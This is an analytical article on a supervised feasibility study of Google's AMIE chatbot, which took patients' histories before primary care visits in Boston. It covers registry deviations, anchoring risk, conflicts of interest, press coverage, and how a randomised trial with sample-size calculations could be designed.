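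According to Brodeur and colleagues, the PCPs agreed overall that AMIE was a valuable tool. Their survey responses were a little less positive, as 11 of 44 answers about helpfulness were neutral or unfavourable. Each survey covered one patient, so a PCP could like AMIE in general and still report that it had been no use for a particular visit.

Some PCPs complained that the email arrived outside the time they normally prepared for clinic, so they reviewed the same patient more than once. Ruth's PCP might read about her heel on Tuesday afternoon, see 20 other people, and have to read it all again on Thursday morning.

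### What the supervisors worried about

Five of the seven AI supervisors agreed to an interview. They thought AMIE was thorough, asked suitable follow-up questions and could steer a rambling patient back to the important details. Its assessments generally matched theirs. After helping patients with set-up problems, they mostly just watched.

Interviews with older patients were often long, so PCPs probably get the longest transcripts for the patients with the most to discuss. A voice version could help with slow typing, but not with long medication lists.

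The supervisors also worried that in wider use AMIE could misjudge an urgent case, feed health anxiety, or lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first explanation one hears. A PCP who reads "plantar fasciitis" at the top of AMIE's list may examine Ruth's heel mainly to confirm it.

AMIE often ranked the right diagnosis below the first entry, so its list could help a PCP who considers all of it but mislead one who stops at the first entry. The supervisors also worried that the lists were too broad in complex cases. Shorter lists would take less time to read but could make anchoring worse, because the PCP would see fewer alternatives.

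Google's earlier study with published puzzle cases is mildly reassuring. Clinicians who used AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, so they weren't simply copying its list. But they had written down their own diagnoses before they saw AMIE's, which probably made them less likely to copy. The Boston PCPs, however, could read AMIE's list before they met the patient.

The preprint reports no case of anchoring, but the team didn't test for it. The team could look for signs of anchoring in the data it already has. It could take the patients for whom a later test or specialist showed that the diagnosis AMIE ranked first was wrong, and count how many of their PCPs put the same diagnosis first in the survey after the visit. It could then compare the PCPs who had read AMIE's list with those who hadn't. There would be few such patients, so only a large difference would mean much.

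Hiding AMIE's list until the PCP has entered a diagnosis would also reduce the risk in routine use. But if the list includes a possibility the PCP didn't expect, the PCP may have to go back and check for it after the examination.

### What routine use would require

The simplest way to address the complaint about double reviews is to deliver the summary when the PCP normally prepares for the visit. Brodeur and colleagues expect workflow changes to solve the problem. But someone may need to act on the summary before then, by ordering a blood test or scheduling an earlier appointment. Without a live supervisor, a clinic would need someone else, perhaps a triage nurse, to read new chats promptly so that the PCP could wait.

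Brodeur and colleagues expect that closer integration with the health record would let the clinic send conversations to PCPs automatically. It would also help with residents' visits, since whichever attending took the case could open the summary. But AMIE's mistakes could then become part of the patient's permanent record, and later clinicians might copy them into their own notes. A label showing which statements came from the chat, and whether a clinician has confirmed them, would make such mistakes easier to trace.

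The preprint's text doesn't give a typical length for the summaries or transcripts, or say how many PCPs read only the summary. Being "more detailed than standard intake notes" helps with completeness but makes it harder for a PCP to read everything in the two minutes before the next patient. A better format might put the complaint, any warning signs and the unanswered questions in a few lines at the top, with the transcript underneath for checking. The PCP would still depend on AMIE to choose what goes in those lines.

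Someone has to be responsible for what the document contains and for what happens if nobody reads it. Suppose Ruth tells AMIE that she had breast cancer six years ago, which makes new bone pain more worrying, but her PCP doesn't open the email and she doesn't mention the cancer again. She would reasonably believe that she had told her doctor. In the study, PCPs made the decisions, but at at least 16 of the visits they hadn't reviewed what the patient had typed.

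Corrections raise a similar problem. Hits Radio reports from the Lancet version that AMIE made something up in one conversation and that clinical information was added in five others. That would account for the six chats that Live Well News says supervisors corrected or added to. A clinic would need a way to put such corrections into the document the PCP receives, and a rule for who has to read it and by when. In comments published by Hits Radio, Tzortziou Brown of the Royal College of GPs asked for "clear clinical accountability" before the British health service adopts such tools.

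### Time saved

The study did not measure whether AMIE saved PCPs time. The preprint reports no figures for visit length or for the time PCPs spent reading or writing their notes afterwards.

The summary could save the PCP time or add to their work. If Ruth's PCP spends three minutes reading it and the visit is then four minutes shorter, the PCP saves one minute, but having to read it twice would turn that into a two-minute loss. These figures are invented and leave out the supervisor's time, but they show why the complaint about repeated reviews matters.

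The interviews suggest that some PCPs used any time they gained to talk more with the patient. That could improve care, but it wouldn't let a short-staffed practice see more people. Brodeur and colleagues describe AMIE as "streamlining the care process", but this is based on the PCPs' impressions in interviews, not on measured time savings.

The team asked patients whether the visit felt more efficient than it would have been without AI, but the preprint's text doesn't report their answers. Those answers would be weak evidence, because each patient had only one visit for the complaint and had to imagine the visit without AI. According to Hits Radio, the researchers list cost and doctors' workload among the subjects for future studies.

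## Checking the published account against the registered plan

The Boston team registered its plans on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of clinical studies, as NCT06911398. A team that has measured 20 things may be tempted to write its paper around the five that came out well, and readers can't tell unless the team listed its plans first.

The team submitted the entry on time. Syfrah gives the submission date as 9 March 2025, 24 days before the study started on 2 April. The entry became public two days after the start.

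The preprint follows much of the registered plan, but with several differences.

| | Register | Preprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMIE's diagnoses | Not shared with patient or PCP | Shown to both |
| AMIE's management plan | Not shared | Not shared |
| Review of records | Four weeks after the visit | Eight weeks |
| Measure of plan quality | A named rubric (MXEKF) | Four separate ratings and a side-by-side comparison |
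| PCP interviews | All participating PCPs | The ten with the most patients |
| When to stop recruiting | At 100 to 200 patients, once new diagnoses stop appearing | At 100 completed chats or 200 consents |

### Who was supposed to see the diagnoses

The difference in the first row matters most. According to MedPath's copy of the entry, the researchers would study AMIE's diagnostic and management plans, which "will not be shared with the patient or physician". But in the study, patients saw AMIE's list of diagnoses in the chat, and PCPs received it with the transcript.

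The team may have had a separate list in mind, since the entry also describes these plans as generated "after the fact". But a reader would expect from the entry that the PCPs reached their diagnoses without seeing AMIE's. If they had, their opinions would have been an independent check on AMIE for the 35 patients whose final diagnosis rested only on the PCP's opinion. Brodeur and colleagues openly report sharing AMIE's list and present this as a difference from earlier studies, but they don't mention that the register describes a different arrangement.

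### Four weeks or eight

The longer wait probably made the final diagnoses more reliable, though it could raise or lower AMIE's score. Suppose that Ruth, the invented patient with the sore heel, is still in pain after six weeks, and an X-ray then shows a stress fracture. At four weeks, her record contains only plantar fasciitis, so AMIE's first entry counts as correct, but by eight weeks the record includes the fracture, so the second entry counts as correct instead.

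A change like this is harmless if the team made it before scoring AMIE's lists, but a team that made it afterwards could pick whichever date gave the better result. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the preprint gives neither a date nor a reason for the change, and the register still listed the four-week period after the team's update in April 2026. The team could show whether the later date made any difference by reporting how many of the 98 diagnoses changed between the fourth and eighth weeks.

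### The missing rubric

The registration listed the Management Reasoning Essential Key Features rubric for judging plans, but the preprint never mentions it. Replacing a registered measure is a warning sign because the original may have produced unfavorable results. Here the replacement measures also produced unfavorable results, since AMIE's plans scored below the PCPs' on cost-effectiveness and practicality. That makes it less likely that the team changed measures to make AMIE look better, but the team should still say whether it used the rubric and what it found.

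The change to the PCP interviews is easier to defend, because many of the 77 PCPs who consented had no patients in the study and would have had nothing to describe.

### Eight primary outcomes and no pass mark

The register lists eight primary outcomes: the number of chats that supervisors stopped, three questionnaires on the quality of the conversation, and four surveys of patients and PCPs. The preprint covers all eight, but for the survey of patients after the visit, its text gives results only for the questions about attitudes to AI.

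Registration limits selective reporting of the rise in those attitudes less than it seems to. The entry lists questionnaires before and after the chat, but not which attitude scale the team would use or how they would test for a change. With a p-value below 0.001, choosing among a handful of analyses is unlikely to explain the rise, but it could still affect which result appears in the abstract.

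A bigger weakness is that the entry sets no threshold for success. Feasibility studies often set one, for example by requiring that 80% of participants finish. Without one, the team could have called the procedure feasible whether 100 of the 114 patients finished or only 70. The entry is also inconsistent, because its description names recruitment as the "primary endpoint" but its eight primary outcomes don't include recruitment.

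MedPath's copy of the registry entry lists 200 patients, while Syfrah's lists 100. Such differences are routine, because researchers replace the target with the actual number once a study has finished. Stopping at 100 was within the registered range. The other registered condition, that recruitment would continue until "saturation of different diagnoses", was too vague to apply, and the preprint's rule is better.

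The register classes the study as observational, and the official title, which appears in another copy of the entry, describes it as a "prospective cohort study". In an observational study, researchers normally follow people without assigning them a treatment or procedure. Here the team gave every participant the chat, and the entry lists AMIE as an intervention. Because of the observational label, anyone who filtered the register for interventional studies of medical chatbots would miss this one.

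### Exclusions and a table that doesn't add up

The registered eligibility rules are shorter than the preprint's and don't mention the patient portal, the ban on phones or the limit of one main complaint. Register entries are often abridged, so these omissions don't show that the team added rules later, but the entry alone suggests a broader group of patients than the study could accept.

The preprint's breakdown of the diagnoses lists one patient under "depression / anxiety" and one under "pregnancy / vaginal bleeding", but neither is necessarily a breach of the exclusion rules. The mental health rule applied to the reason for the visit, and someone who comes in with palpitations may turn out to have anxiety. The "pregnancy / vaginal bleeding" category includes bleeding in patients who aren't pregnant.

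The same breakdown gives a total of 98 study patients, but the counts in its 21 categories add up to 89. The clinic-wide percentages next to them add up to almost 100%, so the gap is probably not due to a category missing from both columns. The nine missing patients weaken any comparison between the study's mix of complaints and the clinic's. For instance, the study appears to have had no patients with metabolic or hormonal problems, compared with 6.4% of the clinic's visits. If all nine belonged in that category, it would make up a larger share of the study's patients than of the clinic's visits.

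### What the reporting checklist leaves open

Brodeur and colleagues included a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist, which sets out what a medical study of a language model should report. They gave a page number for each item. These references are worth checking because some of the information isn't on the pages listed.

For the checklist item on the funder's role, the team cites a page that only names the funder. For the item on how well the raters agreed, the team cites pages that explain how it combined ratings but give no measure of agreement. For the item on the availability of the study's data, the team cites a statement about public datasets used to develop AMIE, which doesn't cover data from the Boston patients.

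That last point is clearer in the register, where the team says it will not share individual patients' data. This is understandable for transcripts, which are hard to anonymise fully. A table of only ratings, with one row per patient, would carry much less risk and let outsiders repeat the comparison between AMIE and the PCPs.

### From the preprint to The Lancet

According to press reports, the Lancet version kept the preprint's main numbers but was more cautious, giving a higher count of corrections and stating plainly that the evidence doesn't yet support autonomous use.

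The preprint has no equally direct sentence. It says that, after further studies, AI agents "may have a role in autonomous assessment and decision making" in some situations. This is compatible with the Lancet sentence, which concerns today's evidence rather than a possible future, but someone who read only the preprint would get a more hopeful view. Reviewers may have asked for the plainer wording in the Lancet, or the team may have chosen it on its own.

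### Who paid and who judged

The register lists the hospital as lead sponsor, the organisation responsible for the study but not necessarily the one paying for it. A copy of the entry published by Veeva Systems lists "industry" among the types of funder but names no company. The preprint names Alphabet and states that Alphabet employees may own stock.

Of the preprint's 48 authors, 32 list only Google Research or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and 15 list only hospitals or Harvard Medical School. The remaining author, Adam Rodman, lists both Google Research and Beth Israel Deaconess. According to the acknowledgements, other Google staff also gave the manuscript a "comprehensive review". Google therefore did much more than fund the study, although the preprint doesn't specify who made the final decisions about the analysis or publication.

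Rodman's roles overlap the most. He was one of the study's five joint leaders and a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period. He also sat on the panel of three that settled the final diagnoses, was one of the two physicians who scored AMIE's lists against them, and labelled the evidence behind each diagnosis. The other two panel members, Peter Brodeur and Jacob Koshy, are joint first authors, and Koshy was the other physician who scored the lists.

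The main safeguard was that the panel settled each diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. But Rodman also checked the transcripts for identifying details before they went to Google, and the transcripts contained AMIE's diagnoses. The preprint doesn't report whether he checked each transcript before or after reviewing that patient's record, so he may have seen AMIE's diagnoses first.

Scoring the lists also required judgement. Leniency over the eight near matches could have inflated the 90% figure only somewhat, because it would still be 82% without them.

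The evaluators who compared AMIE with the PCPs were also authors, and one, Marc Cohen, was another of the joint leaders. Evaluators were not allowed to review chats they had supervised, which kept them from judging their own decisions not to intervene, but they were still not independent of the project.

None of this means that anyone skewed a rating. The team published several results unwelcome to Google, including patients' low trust in AMIE and the PCPs' more practical plans. But people who have spent a year on a project tend to judge close calls in its favor. Physicians from another hospital who had no part in the study could have done the ratings at modest extra cost.

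### Headlines and the studies they would need

The title of Schaekermann's October piece for Google suggests that AI "could improve patient-physician relationships". The registered outcomes don't include the relationship between patients and their physicians. The study's questionnaires did have an item on building a relationship, but it measured how well AMIE had built one with the patient. To support the title, researchers would have to assign patients at random to the chat or an ordinary form, then ask both groups the same questions about their primary care physician.

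Google has described its evidence more modestly elsewhere. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, a Google Research post about a planned trial with the company Included Health, refers to the work so far as simulations and "small-scale feasibility studies", and the second phrase is a fair description of the Boston study.

Hits Radio used the headline "Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs", but the study tested only one chatbot. Showing that it is safe would take thousands of conversations under the supervision a clinic would really use, and showing that it helps diagnose patients would require comparing doctors' accuracy with and without the chat. The article itself is more careful, calling the study small and starting with the finding that AMIE's diagnosis was right in "more than half of cases". That figure is lower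 than the 90% for AMIE's full list of possible diagnoses, but closer to what most people mean by a correct diagnosis.

Campbell credits AI with "giving patients time to talk" and contrasts the chat with the 18 minutes he says bureaucracy allows a doctor. Even without a control group, the study supports part of this claim, because patients typing at home can take longer than a short appointment allows. But a paper form would also give them that time. To show that patients also got more time to talk to their doctor, the researchers would have had to time the visits.

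Other outlets stayed closer to the study's design. Live Well News put "no safety stops in a first clinic study" in its headline and mentioned the single hospital, the lack of a comparison group and Alphabet's funding directly underneath. *AMIE* (2026), from the Lebanese news site Libnanews, says the study provides information about supervised use but does not show that AMIE is effective by itself.

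Two objections from outside experts are well founded, and a reader of the preprint could have raised either one. Victoria Tzortziou Brown of the Royal College of GPs said the debrief might explain patients' warmer attitudes. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that Google's later paper did not address the clinic doctors' more practical plans.

Yesil, a physician, accepts that AMIE can take histories safely under supervision but says that "human doctors still write better treatment plans". The second claim is too favourable to the doctors, because the evaluators' side-by-side preferences were almost evenly split.

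## Testing whether such interviews improve care

Suppose Ruth, the invented patient with the sore heel, chats with AMIE, and her PCP reads the chat and then finds a stress fracture. The PCP might have found it anyway, and Ruth can't repeat the appointment without the chat. A controlled trial gets around this by comparing patients who chat with AMIE to a group who don't, where the two groups otherwise differ only by chance.

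Brodeur and colleagues call for larger comparative studies but don't propose a design. Whoever runs one will have to decide whom to randomise, what the comparison group receives and which outcomes to measure.

### Randomising patients or clinicians

In the simplest design, a computer assigns each patient to a group when they book. Tao, Zhou and colleagues used this design at two hospitals in western China for *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026). Each doctor saw patients from both groups, so an unusually good or careless doctor affected both.

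The drawback is contamination, meaning the control group gets part of the treatment. A PCP who has read 15 transcripts in which AMIE asks about new exercise may start asking everyone with a sore foot about it. Control patients would then benefit from AMIE without using it, and the trial would underestimate its effect.

Randomising clinicians reduces this problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an assistant that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes. The trial involved 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Each officer worked either with or without the assistant for the whole trial, because the team thought it was unrealistic to switch between the two from one patient to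 the next. Some contamination was still possible because officers from both groups shared clinics and could talk, and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access to the assistant.

This design would be awkward at the Boston practice, where patients often see whichever PCP has an opening. A change of PCP could move someone who had already chatted with AMIE into the control group. Patients might also know which group their PCP was in before they agreed to take part, so the two groups could attract different people. Randomising fewer units also makes the groups more likely to differ by chance. In Kenya, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the assistant group but only 9% of those in the control group.

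A clinic could also alternate between periods with and without the chat. Brodeur and colleagues cite DDX-BRO, a trial of diagnostic software in emergency departments that used this kind of crossover design. But PCPs would remember in the "off" weeks what they had learned in the "on" weeks.

For AMIE, randomising patients looks like the better start. PCPs may learn a few good questions from the transcripts, but that won't tell them what a new patient would have told AMIE, or prepare the patient for the visit as answering AMIE's questions would. The researchers could also test for contamination by tracking whether the histories in control patients' notes become more thorough during the trial.

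### Usual care, a paper form or a human interviewer

Comparing AMIE with usual care would test whether it improves on what a clinic does now, but not whether the chatbot itself caused the improvement. Patients might do better because they had spent 15 minutes thinking about their symptoms, and a form could get them to do that for almost nothing.

Comparing AMIE with a form would test whether AMIE's adaptive questions make a difference. The form should be well designed, written for the patient's type of complaint, and sent to the PCP in the same way as AMIE's summary. If the summary were delivered better than the form, AMIE could get better results for that reason alone.

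The third option is to compare AMIE with a nurse or medical assistant who interviews the patient by phone. This would show whether AMIE can do the job as well as a person, but few short-staffed clinics could offer those calls to everyone. So the comparison is more useful for judging AMIE's skill than for deciding whether to buy it.

The best design would probably compare three groups of patients, who either get usual care, fill out a form or are interviewed by AMIE. If the form and AMIE beat usual care by about the same amount, the clinic should use the form.

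The debrief call with a physician complicates any of these comparisons, because it could itself improve care. A trial that kept the debrief would have to offer the control group a similar call. Otherwise, it would test the combined effect of the chat and the physician.

Patients and PCPs will know who has chatted with AMIE, whatever the study's design, but the people who judge the outcomes don't have to, as long as someone first removes all mentions of the chat from the records.

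### What to count

Missed or wrong diagnoses are the most direct measure, since the interview is meant to help the PCP diagnose the patient. But the correct diagnosis is hard to establish. For 35 of the 98 Boston patients, the final diagnosis was the PCP's opinion, which a trial can't use to show that the same PCP was wrong. Researchers would need to contact every patient some weeks later, including those who never came back, and have a panel judge the diagnoses using the same kinds of information for both groups. Extra testing could still distort the result, because more scans in one group will reveal more diagnoses.

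That is one reason to count tests as well. Another is that a PCP may order tests to rule out some diagnoses on AMIE's list. The clinic's records would show every test and its price, but deciding which tests were unnecessary takes more judgement. A fall in testing is good only if missed diagnoses don't rise.

Visit length is easy to measure and doesn't require an expert panel. The total should include time spent reading the interview and any supervisor's time. But a shorter visit helps the clinic more directly than it helps the patient.

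Return visits can reveal patients who didn't get better, but a return may also be sensible follow-up, and a clinic's records don't show when patients go to another clinic instead. So Agweyu and colleagues phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment failure if the patient had come back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

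Serious harm matters most to patients, but it is too rare to be the main outcome of a trial of ordinary size.

### How many patients a trial would need

Suppose PCPs get the diagnosis wrong for 10% of patients without the chat, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 7%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

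Here p₁ is the error rate without the chat and p₂ the rate with it. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. So:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03² = 7.84 × 0.1551 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,350

The trial would need about 2,700 patients in total. At the Boston study's pace of 98 patients in eight months, one clinic would take about 18 years to recruit them. If every urgent care patient took part, recruitment would take about 15 months.

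The formula for the number of patients divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so detecting a small difference takes many patients. If a paper form reduced errors to 8% and AMIE reduced them to 7%, a trial would need almost 11,000 patients per group to show that AMIE was better than the form.

The choice of outcome also makes a big difference:

| Outcome | Without the chat | With the chat | Patients per group |
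| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average visit length | 20 minutes | 18 minutes | 250 |
| Visits with a needless test | 30% | 25% | 1,250 |
| Wrong or missed diagnosis | 10% | 7% | 1,350 |
| Unplanned return visit | 15% | 12% | 2,030 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 54,700 |

(The first row uses the version of the formula for averages and assumes a standard deviation of 8 minutes. The rates in the last row are those of the Kenyan trial, and the rest are invented.)

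These numbers assume that everyone in the AMIE group finishes the chat and that every PCP reads the result. In Boston, 88% of the patients who started the chat finished it, and PCPs reported reading the material in 73% of the surveys they returned. A trial should still count all patients in the group they were assigned to (an "intention-to-treat" analysis), because excluding those who gave up would leave the AMIE group with a larger share of patients who are good with computers. But if the chat helps only when the PCP reads it, completion and reading rates like Boston's would reduce a 3-point benefit to about 1.9 points, and the trial would need about 3,500 patients per group instead of 1,350.

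Randomising PCPs further raises the number of patients needed, because patients of the same PCP tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. Researchers multiply n by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per PCP and ρ measures how similar the results of one PCP's patients are. With 20 patients per PCP and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1.38. The trial would then need about 1,860 patients and 93 PCPs in each group, or 186 PCPs in all, but the Boston practice has only 181 clinicians.

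### Chatbots and shorter visits

The trial by Tao and colleagues is the closest so far to the one AMIE needs. Their chatbot, PreA, took a history and wrote a report for a hospital specialist, with up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The analysis covered 2,069 patients or relatives of patients in three groups. One group used PreA on their own, one used it with help from a staff member, and one used no chatbot.

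Consultations were 29% shorter after PreA alone, averaging 3.14 minutes compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists spent about 11 seconds more reading PreA's report than the control report, so the net reduction was about 65 seconds per patient. Patients who used PreA also rated ease of communication with the specialist higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

This supports the Boston PCPs' impression that they could spend less of the visit gathering facts, but the amount of time saved probably doesn't carry over to Boston. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital without a referral, and the control report gave the specialist only the patient's age and sex. A Boston PCP without AMIE would still have had the patient's record. The specialists also knew which patients had used PreA, and may have moved faster because they expected to.

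One of the trial's most striking results is nearly meaningless because the control report gave only the patient's age and sex. Specialists rated PreA's report 3.69 out of 5 for helping them coordinate care and the control report 1.73, but almost any description of the patient's symptoms would have beaten the control report. A comparison group that filled out a paper form would have been much more informative.

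The group with staff help did no better than the group that used PreA alone. Average consultation times differed by 0.03 minutes, and with nearly 700 patients in each group, a real difference of more than about 20 seconds is unlikely. Patients used their own phones and finished in about three and a half minutes. This is further evidence that the supervision setup caused much of the technical problems in Boston, although the staff who helped in China were not physicians checking for dangerous advice.

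Tao and colleagues didn't measure whether patients' health improved or whether specialists made fewer mistakes. In a sample of 876 clinical notes, a computer model could not reliably identify which patients had used PreA, and the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments didn't differ significantly between the groups. The team takes this as evidence that specialists weren't copying the chatbot. But the trial also found no sign that the chatbot changed their decisions, whereas the Boston PCPs thought AMIE had changed what they did in 25 of 44 cases. Many of the Chinese notes had blanks, so the comparison could have missed real changes.

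*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second trial from the same group, tested a related chatbot for home use in communities with few resources. Tao and colleagues say its design emphasized access and helping people understand AI more than preparing a doctor for a visit, so it is less similar to AMIE's use in Boston.

The interviews may not save time. In Kenya, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the assistant, though that assistant worked during the visit and did not interview patients.

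### Better advice and patients' health

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied a system already in daily use at a virtual urgent care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. The system, made by the company K Health, asks patients about 25 questions in five minutes and reads their health record. It then gives the doctor a ranked list of diagnoses and suggests prescriptions, tests and referrals. It uses older kinds of machine learning and fixed rules instead of a large language model.

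The team looked back at 461 video visits from the summer of 2024. Experienced physicians rated the system's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the treating doctors' decisions optimal in 67%. They rated 2.8% of the system's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result is less favourable to AI than it looks. The raters knew which recommendations came from the system, K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating. The visits covered only complaints on which the system had done well before, such as coughs and urinary symptoms. The team also left out 133 visits in which the system had withheld its advice because of uncertainty about whether the patient needed emergency care. Withholding advice in such cases is a sensible safety feature, but leaving out those visits removed some of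 the hardest cases from the comparison.

K Health's system could read the patient's record, and its good ratings fit Brodeur and colleagues' view that AMIE's plans suffered from missing information. The ratings are weak support for that view, however, because the raters mainly checked whether care followed guidelines, while AMIE fell behind on cost and practicality. Zeltzer and colleagues also found that doctors adapted better than the system when new information came up during the visit. AMIE's interviews took place up to five days before the appointment, which leaves more time for the facts to change.

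Zeltzer and colleagues also had no group without the AI interview, and they didn't know whether the doctors had seen the AI's advice, because doctors had to scroll down to find it. Their study adds to the evidence that such systems can give good advice but, like the Boston study, doesn't show whether patients benefit.

The Kenyan trial did measure how patients fared. Reviewers of 2,000 visits rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the assistant. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower in the assistant group. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish whether the assistant helped patients.

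Part of the problem was the sample size. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their study to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but few changes to primary care have that large an effect. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, which agrees with the last row of the table above.

The clinicians' behaviour may also have played a part. The trial's experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 of these cases and ignored it in 232. Similarly, a PCP could read an accurate summary from AMIE and not act on it.

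The Boston evaluators' ratings of AMIE's plans are the same kind of evidence as the Kenyan ratings of notes, and the Kenyan trial shows that better ratings don't guarantee a measurable improvement in health. However, the Kenyan trial is a less direct guide to pre-visit interviews, because its assistant had only what the clinician typed, so it could not uncover a symptom that nobody had asked about.

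### Patients using a chatbot without a doctor

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that Sorin and Klang cite, which involved 1,298 members of the public. Participants read fictional medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned them either to consult one of three language models or to use any source they liked.

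The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group.

AMIE's design addresses part of this problem. It asks the questions, so patients don't have to know which facts matter, and in Boston a PCP interpreted its list. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict AMIE's results, but it is a strong reason not to assume they would hold if patients had to act on the list themselves. The experiment also used invented illnesses, and people may describe their own symptoms more fully than scripted ones.

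Google has run a much larger randomised study of symptom interviews, described in Google Research's *SymptomAI*. Each of the 13,917 participants talked to one of five experimental AI set-ups. This is a good way to compare how well different styles of interview lead to correct diagnoses, but to learn whether any of them improves care, Google would also need a group that went to the doctor without an AI interview.

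### Google's randomised study with Included Health

On 3 February 2026, a month before the Boston preprint appeared, Google Research announced a randomised study with Included Health, a US company that provides care by video and phone. The plan, which still needed approval from an ethics board, was to recruit consenting patients across the country and compare Google's AI with standard clinical practice. In June, Google said it had launched the study, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing, but neither reports results.

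The control group is the main improvement over the Boston study. Recruiting nationwide should also bring in patients faster and reduce the dependence on one teaching hospital. The announcement leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the design, including the number of patients, the main outcome, what the AI will do before or during the visit, and whether a physician will watch the conversations live.

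The study may not test the version of AMIE that the Boston patients used. The announcement describes systems "drawing from" AMIE and two other Google projects: a health coach that uses data from wearable devices and an agent that helps people find health information. Good results would support the new system more than the 2025 version of AMIE.

A thorough history may also be worth more on a video call than in an office, because the doctor can't squeeze Ruth's heel. A benefit in virtual visits would be encouraging for a practice like the one in Boston, but the practice would still need to test the chat with patients its PCPs can examine in person.
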